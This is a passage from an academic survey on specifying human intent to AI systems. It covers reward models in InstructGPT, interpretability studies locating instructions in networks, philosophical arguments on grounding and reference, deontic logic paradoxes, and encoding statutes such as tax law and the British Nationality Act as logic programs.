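The reward model is a specification because the training algorithm uses its scores to determine which behaviour is better. During reinforcement learning, these scores are the algorithm's only information about what people want, apart from the penalty for change. But they only rank responses and don't establish which are acceptable. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. The loss doesn't ensure that a good threshold for one prompt is also good for another.

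The scores reflected the judgements of about 40 contractors, who followed written instructions from OpenAI's researchers. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what OpenAI's customers wanted, and they skipped very unclear requests. The researchers acknowledged that a customer might have meant something else. They also described the result as alignment with the preferences of a specific group rather than with "human values" in general.

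The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To test whether the scores would apply to other judges, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the groups they were trained on. The drop is small, but everyone in the test had passed the same screening, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model would predict customers' choices.

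### What current training adds

Laboratories still collect human preferences, but they have added other sources of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training, the stage after text prediction, which aims to teach the models the values in a written "constitution". The training data includes text from other models, and paid workers choose between responses. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports improvements to alignment in both the composition of the pre-training data and the grading of responses during reinforcement learning.

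*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) shows how such grading can work for detailed instructions. It treats an instruction as a task plus a set of constraints, and a response follows the instruction only if it meets all of them. A program checks the "hard" constraints, such as length and format, and another language model judges the "soft" ones, such as style and coherence. For "Reply to this complaint politely in under 100 words", the program counts the words and the other model judges whether the reply is polite.

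The word count is a small formal specification, with an exact boundary at 100. The boundary for politeness depends on the judge model, which has its own training history, so it is harder to say whose judgements the finished model encodes. With InstructGPT, one could at least trace those judgements to the contractors and the instructions they worked from.

### Finding an instruction inside a network

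In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for where a network stores an instruction. They gave small open models called OLMo-2 an instruction followed by a query, for example "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and then an adjective. They saved the vectors at the full stop that ended the instruction, then ran the model again with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction and pasted the saved vectors over the filler's. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The vectors at the full stop therefore carried the instruction, and they had formed before the model processed the query.

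However, the instruction was in more than one place. Pasting vectors at two layers at the same time had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so testing one part of the network at a time can underestimate how much a part matters.

The same researchers also reworded instructions in 200 ways. A simple classifier could identify an instruction's task from its vectors with more than 98 percent accuracy, however the instruction was worded. This was already true of models trained only to predict text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that post-training adds the next step, in which the instruction's vectors determine which parts of the network process the query. Their evidence comes from models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and from short instructions that were complete before the query began, whereas everyday requests often mix instruction and query.

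Longer instructions are harder to recover. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter, a modified copy of a language model, to list the instructions another model had received. Its only input was the other model's internal states as that model wrote the last 128 tokens of its reply. The interpreter recovered 98 percent of the instructions in ordinary prompts and 76 percent in prompts full of constraints on role, style and format. Only about 2 percent of the items it listed had no support in the prompt or the reply.

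Part of this information was in the reply, since a polite email suggests that someone asked for politeness. To separate what the reply revealed from what the internal states carried over from the prompt, the researchers kept the reply the same but blocked attention from it to the prompt. Recovery fell only to 93 percent for ordinary prompts, but to 48 percent for the heavily constrained ones. Some of that fall may come from testing the interpreter under conditions absent from its training. Even so, the internal states evidently contained information about constraints that would be hard to guess from the reply.

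The interpreter sometimes listed instructions that nobody had typed, such as "be polite" or "do not reveal confidential information", when the context supported them. But an instruction can be present in a network without affecting what the network does. In a test with 1,500 harmful requests, the interpreter recovered 62 percent of the harmful instructions even though the model carried out none of them. Gressel and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found which instructions drive behaviour.

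*RealControlBench* (2026) tests whether an internal direction can replace a written instruction. It derives the direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in one instruction, such as to write entirely in lower case. It then applies the direction while the model answers a query that doesn't contain the instruction, and a program checks whether the reply follows the instruction.

### What training cannot guarantee

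Even a perfect map of these vectors would not provide a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it makes some responses extremely unlikely but rules none out.

What a model treats as a good response also depends on the examples in its training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, which covered only about 13,000 prompts. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of tasks in the public collections. These were largely tasks that are easy to score, such as classifying texts and answering questions, which made up about 18 percent of what customers asked for. Most customers wanted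 open-ended writing or brainstorming. The method doesn't guarantee that a model will handle requests unlike anything in its training data, though InstructGPT coped with code.

Wording matters for a similar reason. In logic, the robot's nursery rule, G(b → ¬n), has the same truth conditions as ¬F(b ∧ n), and a program can prove that they are equivalent, so a parent may write either. "Keep out of the nursery while the baby is asleep" and "Don't go in there during naps" are different inputs to a network. Training can give them similar vectors, as it did with the 200 rewordings, but similar vectors don't ensure the same behaviour. Before instruction tuning, wording could have a large effect. Two of InstructGPT's developers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before the instructions given to GPT-3. Adding the better text reduced the contractors' preference for InstructGPT from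 85 to 71 percent, without any change to GPT-3's weights.

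## Do symbols or text alone settle what words refer to?

The rule that keeps the robot out of the nursery works only if "nursery" refers to the right room. Researchers call the link between a word or atom and the things it refers to "grounding". A formula contains only symbols and a training text contains only words, so neither includes the room itself. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several arguments that symbols or text alone do not settle this link.

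### Definitions made of more symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition just leads to more Chinese words. Harnad thought a program working only with symbols was in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but nothing in the program connects the symbols to what they refer to.

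According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies his grounding problem more broadly, to both logical formulas and ordinary text, because words are symbols too.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also describes Harnad's proposed solution. A small set of basic symbols would get their meaning from perception, through representations that sort what the system senses into categories. All other symbols would be defined by combining the basic ones. Harnad wanted to use a neural network for the sorting and a symbolic system for the combining, because each is good at that task. For example, "nursery" could be defined as "room with a cot", provided that the network can recognise rooms and cots.

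### Swapping the kitchen and the nursery

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows why adding more true sentences that contain a word does not fix what the word refers to. For example, a house has two rooms, with the cooker and the robot in room A and the cot in room B. The table gives two readings of the same words.

| Expression | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
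| "the kitchen" | Room A | Room B |
| "the nursery" | Room B | Room A |
| "x is in y" | x is in room y | x is in the room other than y |
| "The robot is in the kitchen" | True | True |
| "The robot is in the nursery" | False | False |

Adding "the cooker is in the kitchen" doesn't rule out the swapped reading. On that reading, the sentence means that the cooker is in the room other than room B, which is also true.

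The same thing happens with every formula. Let π be the function that exchanges the two rooms and leaves everything else alone. The swapped reading takes whatever a word applied to and applies the word to its image under π instead. For any atom P(a),

π(a) is in π(P) if and only if a is in P,

so the atom keeps its truth value. "Not", "and" and the temporal operators depend only on the truth values of their parts, and "for every" still ranges over the same things. The robot's formula, F k ∧ G(b → ¬n), is therefore true of exactly the same runs on both readings.

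Putnam showed that even fixing a sentence's truth value in every possible world does not settle what its words refer to. Some possible worlds contain both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree. If "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in those worlds, and both words are given suitable referents in the other worlds, "a cat is on a mat" is true in the same worlds as it is under the usual meanings. As the philosopher Azzouni puts it, a set of sentences with fixed truth values can do little by itself to fix reference.

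Philosophers have looked for something besides symbols and text that could settle what words refer to. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis considers adding new words to a language that already has fairly determinate reference. "The nursery is the room with the cot" works well as a definition of "nursery" if "room" and "cot" already refer to the right things, but definitions like this can't explain how the first words got their reference. To explain that, Lewis relied on a distinction between natural and arbitrary classes, which van Fraassen (1997) describes in another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*. On this view, being in a room is a more natural relation than being in the other room, so the usual reading is the correct one.

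Lewis's answer may explain why people's words refer as they do, but it wouldn't help a family whose robot has a mislabelled map. Suppose an installer swaps the labels "nursery" and "kitchen" on the map. A proof that the software never sets n to "true" while the baby sleeps is still valid, because it concerns the atoms and not the rooms. But the robot will drive into the nursery during a nap, and the family will discover the mistake only by watching the robot or checking the map.

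### Many rules for the same examples

Examples leave a similar gap. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke presented a problem about following rules that he had found in Wittgenstein's work. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the usual sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what makes 125, rather than 5, the answer to 68 + 57 that fits what this person has always meant by "plus". Their past answers don't settle this. Telling them to count two heaps separately and then together doesn't settle it either, because they also learned "count" from finitely many examples.

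A user who specifies a program by examples faces a practical version of this problem. The example that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4 rules out keeping one copy of each number, but it still fits the rule "drop every number that occurs exactly twice", which would keep a number that occurs three times. Another example can exclude that rule, but no finite set of examples excludes every alternative.

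A formula does better here because "c(x) = 1" covers every possible list. One can ask Kripke's question about the "=" sign too, but people and computers agree on how to use it. In Kripke's own solution, which also rests on agreement, a community treats someone as meaning addition if their answers match everyone else's. A neural network has no such formula. Many rules fit its training examples, so its behaviour on new cases depends on which of them its training favours.

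### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, so their claim is about recovering what people want as well as about reference.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks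 A, who has some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller think it would fail.

They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a text predictor from 2019, which produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" The story has proved a poor forecast of what language models could do. Bursuc and colleagues found that by 2025 models could write programs together with proofs of their correctness.

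That success doesn't refute the argument, because the argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller accept that systems can learn meaning from other data to the extent that it represents communicative intent. The contractors' rankings that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT are data of this kind, since each ranking was a person's judgement about what someone had asked for. The octopus argument therefore doesn't show that today's assistants can't recover intent, but it does give a reason to ask which part of their training could have taught them about it.

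### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run. They thought it unreasonable to expect such a model to execute a program. But the code on GitHub includes tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and programmers mostly write assertions that are true. Bender and Koller replied that the model could use these tests only if someone had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

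Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized this disagreement. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a chosen context, and it always gets the right answer. After finitely many queries, it must store a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then use two stored representations to determine whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. A class of languages can be "emulated" if one learner succeeds for every language in it.

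The first theorem is that learners can emulate the class of strongly transparent languages. In such a language, an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, since 2 + 6 is 8 wherever it appears. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then stores that string's position. "2 + 6" and "4 + 4" lead to the same string, so they get the same number. The search always ends because it would eventually reach the expression itself.

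This method fails when an expression's value depends on its context, because there is no single value to store. The second theorem describes a class of languages that no learner can emulate. Each language has a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a visible number n and an expression, leq(), that is true if n < m. The learner must work out when leq() has the same value as "True".

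1. Suppose m is infinite. The learner tries finitely many values of n, the largest of which is N, and the answer is always "same".
2. If m were N + 1, the learner would get exactly the same answers, so it would store the same representations.
3. When n = N + 1, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second. The same representations can't give both results.

The hidden number works like the 57 in Kripke's example, except that it can always lie just beyond the cases the learner has tried.

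A learner that knows m in advance has no difficulty, so context-dependence alone doesn't make the task impossible. The impossibility also requires n to be unbounded. If n is at most a million, the learner can find where the answers change in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about English, and they require the learner to be right in every context, which people never are. But they point out that the theorem would also hold if the answers revealed speakers' intents. No finite number of clarifying questions can guarantee that a learner matches a user's intent in unlimited cases, although a few may be enough for the cases the user will meet.

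Trained networks showed a similar pattern. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a network like GPT-2 on equations between formulas built from "true", "false", "not", "and" and "or". A simple classifier given the network's vectors could tell with 98.8 percent accuracy whether two new formulas were equivalent. When the researchers changed the language so that some negations reversed the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9 percent. Even with the original language, accuracy was no better than chance unless the training data included equations of the form a = a.

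Wu and colleagues also tested English sentences such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". Both refer to the same man, but someone who doesn't know Gagarin went to space may want to meet him without wanting to meet the first person in space. With "speaks" instead of "wants", swapping two names for the same language makes no difference. When sentences contained both kinds of verb, classifiers given vectors from GPT-2 and BERT, another early model, did no better than chance at telling whether a swap mattered. Those models are long out of date, but the example is still relevant to intent. The choice of description matters with "wants", so a machine that replaces one description of a thing with another may no longer be doing what the person asked for.

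### Meaning from other words and other people

One reply to the octopus argument is that meaning doesn't require reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't learn by perceiving the things themselves. On this view, whether a model's internal states have meaning depends on how they relate to one another, so training on text alone doesn't rule out meaning.

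This is a good account of requests such as "remove duplicates", where the relevant facts are about numbers and lists. It works less well for the robot. Conceptual roles distinguish "kitchen" from "nursery" by linking one to cookers and the other to cots, but the swapped reading preserves all those relations, so they don't determine which room each word refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that a language model could inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text, just as people inherit it from other speakers. Their argument relies on the fact that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) recounts their example of Lucy, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false. She still refers to him when she uses his name, because she picked it up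 from a community that uses it for him.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* disputes this. Someone can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so Lucy's case is compatible with the view that reference requires an intention to refer. If reference does require that intention, a model needs more than a word's history to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection, and the dispute is now about what kind of intention reference requires and whether models have it.

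Specifying intent doesn't depend on who is right. Even if "nursery" in a model's output does refer to nurseries, that is only the word's public, linguistic meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that philosophers distinguish this from speaker meaning, which is what a particular person intends to communicate. A family may call the study "the nursery" because the baby sleeps there, and neither a model nor a new babysitter can learn that from how English speakers in general use the word.

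### Entailment from word order

Text may still contain enough information to work out what follows from a request. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved this under strong assumptions. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y if and only if

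p(xy) = p(xx).

If x is "John has two cats" and y is "John has a cat", then y is true whenever x is. A speaker who has just said x is therefore as likely to say y as to repeat x. If y could be false while x was true, some speakers who said x would never go on to say y, so p(xy), the probability of x followed by y, would be lower than the probability of x repeated.

Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem instead assumes speakers who follow a version of Grice's principles, balancing information against effort and gaining nothing by repeating what the listener already knows. With $ for the end of the text, x entails y if and only if

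p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. Checking this requires exact probabilities for texts that people hardly ever write. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences in a collection the size of GPT-3's training data would be enough for four-word sentences, but that ten-word sentences would need ten million times as much text. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences that aren't in its training data, but they doubted that the models of the time could do so accurately enough.

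Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried the test on models such as Llama 2 in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). It detected entailment well above chance, and generally did better with models that were better at predicting text. But on most of the data it worked in reverse. Sentences entailed by the previous one were more likely, where the theory implied they would be less likely. In books, news, reviews and other texts, the researchers found that between about 0.2 and 1.9 percent of sentences were entailed by the five before them. Speakers who avoided all redundancy would produce far fewer, but people repeat themselves for emphasis and sum up what they have said. The researchers also mention, in a note on the 2022 theorem, that the test can mistake sentences that almost contradict each other for entailments.

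The theorem therefore models speakers incorrectly, but the experiment supports its broader claim that text carries information about entailment. This is compatible with Putnam's argument, because permuting what words refer to leaves entailment unchanged. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" even if "cat" refers to cherries. A model can use entailment to infer that a robot in the nursery is not outside it, and still identify the wrong room as the nursery.

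### Looking for a situation inside a network

Researchers have also looked for representations of the world in networks trained on text. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's vectors.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether the vectors in two early language models, BART and T5, encoded the situation at the end of a text, including changes the text didn't mention. One set of texts listed the contents of some beakers and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other came from text adventures with rooms, keys and chests. For T5, a linear probe identified the final contents of 75.5 percent of beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 62.7 percent. In the text adventures, the probe got every fact about an object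 or pair of objects right 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for guessing the most common state. It recovered the complete situation much less often, in 14.3 percent of the beaker texts and 53.8 percent of the adventures.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the vectors. They took one text in which someone drained the first beaker and another in which someone drained the second. They pasted the second text's vectors for the second beaker into the first text's representation. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the edit, 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 wrote were consistent with both being empty. Without the edit, 37.9 percent were consistent for the first text and 29.1 percent for the second. The vectors evidently affected what the model wrote about the beakers.

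Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. They trained a network from scratch on 500,000 random programs. Before each program, the training data included five pairs of grids showing where things were before and after the program ran, but not in between. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a correct program 92.4 percent of the time. Jin and Rinard also used probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it from the network's internal states as it wrote. The strongest probe's average accuracy was 82.3 percent.

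The probe might have calculated the positions itself from a record of the commands in the vectors. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings (for example, "turn right" now meant "move") and trained new probes to recover the resulting positions from the same vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, these positions should have been about as easy to recover as the original ones. Accuracy fell to 76.1 percent for the strongest probe, and from 79.1 to 66.7 percent for a simpler one. The network had therefore learned something about what the commands do, although the probes could still do a good deal of the calculation.

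This is evidence against the view that predicting text can never produce a representation of what a program does. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, whose Java example excluded inputs and outputs. It doesn't answer Putnam's argument. Someone could read every row of Karel's grids from right to left and take "turn right" to mean "turn left", with the compass directions reversed to match. All the training examples would still be correct, so the network can track the robot without any information about which way is right.

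### Connecting words to a particular room

Pictures and actions can supply the link between words and things that text leaves out. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on English text and, separately, on photographs. They thought it could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", because nothing paired the words with the images. Captions provide that pairing, as do records of conversations that show whether the listener did what the speaker wanted. The octopus argument in its original form therefore doesn't apply to a model trained on captioned images, or on instructions paired with a robot's actions. A formal specification also needs something to connect its symbols to the world, such as a sensor in the nursery doorway that sets the value of n.

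A model can learn from captions what nurseries usually look like, but the robot needs information from the family to find out which room they mean. A parent can take the robot to the room and say "this is the nursery". Kripke's problem then arises again, because the parent may mean this room, whichever room has the cot, or whichever room the baby sleeps in. All three pick out the same room until the family moves the cot to the spare room and the baby falls asleep on the sofa. Someone defining n in logic would have to choose one of the three, and could choose wrongly, whereas a learned model can act without anyone having chosen, and the parents may not find out which one it has learned until the cot moves.

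## Can rules of conduct be written in logic?

Suppose the family has shown the robot the right room and told it to stay out during naps. If the robot goes in anyway, they still want it to leave quietly. The formula G(b → ¬n) doesn't express this, because once the robot has violated it, it remains false whatever the robot does next.

A norm, or rule about what ought to be done, can still apply after someone has broken it, and people often add another norm for that case. For example, a law may set a speed limit and also require speeding drivers to pay a fine. Logicians have found it hard to write even two or three such norms as formulas without getting absurd results.

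### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard system adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that OA means "it ought to be that A". Permission is ¬O¬A, which means that there is no duty to avoid A. The system has two axioms of its own:

- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that A leads to B, and A ought to be, then B ought to be.
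- D: OA → ¬O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

It also has a rule that if A is provable in the logic, so is OA.

The truth conditions use possible worlds. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be, and OA is true at a world if A is true in all of that world's ideal worlds. Axiom D corresponds to the assumption that every world has at least one ideal world.

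The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sorts the system's many puzzles by the principle each depends on. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published one of the best known in 1941. Let p be "you post the letter" and b be "you burn the letter".

1. p → (p ∨ b), because "p or b" is true whenever p is.
2. O(p → (p ∨ b)), because line 1 is provable.
3. Op → O(p ∨ b), from line 2 and axiom K.
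4. Op, the instruction to post the letter.
5. O(p ∨ b), from lines 3 and 4.

So anyone who ought to post the letter ought to post it or burn it. Defenders of the system reply that this is harmless because Op is still in force, so someone who burns the letter has still done wrong. That is correct as long as the original instruction accompanies the derived one. But if a manager gives an assistant only line 5, the assistant can comply by burning the letter. The derived duty is too loose a specification, and English speakers would also hear it as offering a choice.

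The same reasoning works for any A and B where A → B is provable. A textbook chapter, also called *Deontic Logic*, uses it to explain the Good Samaritan paradox. If it ought to be that a traveller is injured and a passer-by helps him, it follows that the traveller ought to be injured.

### What to do after a breach

A harder puzzle comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. And he doesn't go. These four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", a natural formalisation is:

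1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

The contradiction takes four more lines.

5. Ot, from lines 1 and 2 by axiom K.
6. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
7. ¬O¬t, from line 5 by axiom D.
8. O¬t ∧ ¬O¬t, from lines 6 and 7.

Writing the conditionals differently doesn't help. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g alone, since a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, but so does O(¬g → p) for any statement p, even one that describes a crime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reports that in many similar systems, too, either the formulas contradict one another or at least one follows from the others.

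Anything follows from a contradiction, so a code of conduct written in this logic would become useless as soon as someone broke it, which is when its rules about breaches are needed.

Dropping axiom D removes this contradiction but leaves another problem. Suppose one parent tells the robot to fetch the laundry and the other tells it not to. By Ross's reasoning, the duty to fetch the laundry implies a duty to fetch the laundry or smash a vase. Combined with the duty not to fetch it, this implies a duty to smash a vase. Van der Torre and Tan block this argument by allowing duties to be combined only in a first phase of reasoning and weakened only in a second, so a duty weakened with "or" can't then be combined with another.

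### Three repairs and their costs

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O with a conditional operator, O(B | A), which means that B is true in the best of the worlds where A is true. Jones's options can be ranked from best to worst: go and tell them he is coming, go without telling them, stay at home without telling them, and stay at home after telling them he would come. Under this ranking, his obligations don't contradict each other. He ought to go, because he goes in the best world. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, and given that he stays at home, he ought not to.

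The drawback is that these formulas and ¬g no longer imply that Jones ought, without qualification, not to tell them. Deriving that conclusion requires a further principle about which facts count as fixed. If Jones's own plan to stay at home counts as fixed, he can use it to excuse himself from telling anyone. Exceptions become easy to state, since "given a sleeping baby, stay out" is compatible with "given a sleeping baby and a fire, go in". But for the same reason, the rule for sleeping babies doesn't automatically apply once another fact is added, even an irrelevant one such as the day being Tuesday.

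In defeasible logics, rules hold only "normally", and a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. The family can write "if the baby is asleep, stay out" and "if a blanket is over the baby's face, go in", and rank the blanket rule higher. They don't have to add that the sleeping-baby rule still applies when an irrelevant fact is true, such as that it is Tuesday. But someone has to supply the ranking, and a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was correct before, so checking a few rules at a time shows little about how the full set will behave. The system must also distinguish an exception from a breach. A fire removes the duty to stay out, but the duty remains if the robot is in the nursery by mistake. If the rule "if you are inside, leave quietly" could defeat that duty, the system would not register the breach.

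Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty, not as a statement that is true or false. It takes facts as input and returns duties as output. Jones's norms are (always, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t). Given the fact ¬g, the method finds the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. No such set can contain (always, g), because its output, g, contradicts ¬g. The other two norms give ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. But the output no longer includes the duty to go, so recording that he broke it takes a separate calculation. If two norms conflict with each other, there may be several largest sets, and the designer has to decide which duties to keep.

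Rules about breaches can be written in logic, but the writer has to choose a logic as well as the rules, and the same rules can have different consequences in different logics.

### A statute as a program

Some laws mostly define a status, such as citizenship, and this avoids much of the difficulty with "ought". Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Every rule has the form "A if B and C and …". A simplified version of the Act's opening provision is:

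x acquires British citizenship at birth if

- x was born in the United Kingdom,
- x was born on or after the day the Act took effect, and
- a parent of x was then a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion and prompts the user for facts it lacks, such as where Peter was born. It can also display the rules behind its answer. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules.

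The Act was a favourable case because it was fairly self-contained and no court decisions had yet complicated its meaning. Even so, it doesn't define phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that these conditions were met and gave qualified answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Act gives a minister discretion, the group added a rule with the minister's decision to use that discretion as a condition. In both cases a person still has to make the judgement.

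The Act's provision for abandoned babies caused a different problem. Unless someone shows otherwise, the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a parent who qualifies. Prolog normally treats a statement it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple translation of the provision into Prolog therefore concludes that neither parent qualifies and denies the baby citizenship under this provision, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. The group's practical solution was to have the user supply the negative information about the parents.

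The group often had to change rules it had already written because of later sections of the Act. It considered this trial and error unavoidable, since there is no rigorous way to prove that the rules capture the Act.

### No vehicles in the park

"Good character" is obviously vague, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even words that seem precise can turn out to have unclear boundaries, because nobody can define them for every situation that might arise. He called this open texture. One of his examples is an animal that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. People who have always used the word "cat" without difficulty have no rule for deciding whether this animal is a cat.

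The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it isn't clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of unsettled ones, where a judge has to look beyond the rule. In 1958 Lon Fuller objected that even core cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the ban was probably not meant to keep out memorials.

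The ban is easy to write as a formula: ∀x[vehicle(x) → ¬in-park(x)]. The formula is exact, but "vehicle(x)" is hard to define. If a drafter defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, bicycles may enter the park but electric wheelchairs may not. Even a perfect definition would not solve the problem of Fuller's truck, because the rule itself is too strict.

### Tax law as a test

SARA, a test of reasoning about statutes, largely removes open texture. It consists of nine sections of US tax law and 376 invented cases. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), its creators edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous. In 276 cases the question is whether a statement follows from the law and the facts, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes.

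The original paper, *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), reports that a Prolog program with hand-written rules solved every case under this tidied law. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) reports that BERT, an early language model, did little better than always giving the more common answer. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 tax calculations because GPT-3 was so poor with large numbers.

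Language models have improved a lot since then. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested them in two ways. In the direct test, a model read the statutes and answered the question itself. In the Prolog test, the model translated only the facts of the case into Prolog, and a program applied SARA's hand-written rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models released in late 2025.

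| Model | Does it follow? Direct | Does it follow? Prolog | Exact tax, direct | Exact tax, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95 | 87 | 81 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 86 | 82 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 86 | 73 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 85 | 70 | 83 |

Prolog helped the models with calculations, but they did better without it when they only had to say whether a statement followed. The hand-written rules are correct for all these cases, so the errors in the Prolog columns come from translating the facts.

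The direct scores may also be inflated, because SARA has been public since 2020. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out SARA's original wording from close paraphrases, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90 percent after a correction for guessing. They then changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions involving numbers, GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98 to 73 percent, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95. Memorisation may not explain the whole fall, because many of the new questions proposed a tax bill only 1 to 5 percent away from the right one, which is a harder error to spot. The researchers also supplied the amended rules to Prolog, so the stable accuracy shows only that the models could still translate the facts, and doesn't show whether they could formalise a new law.

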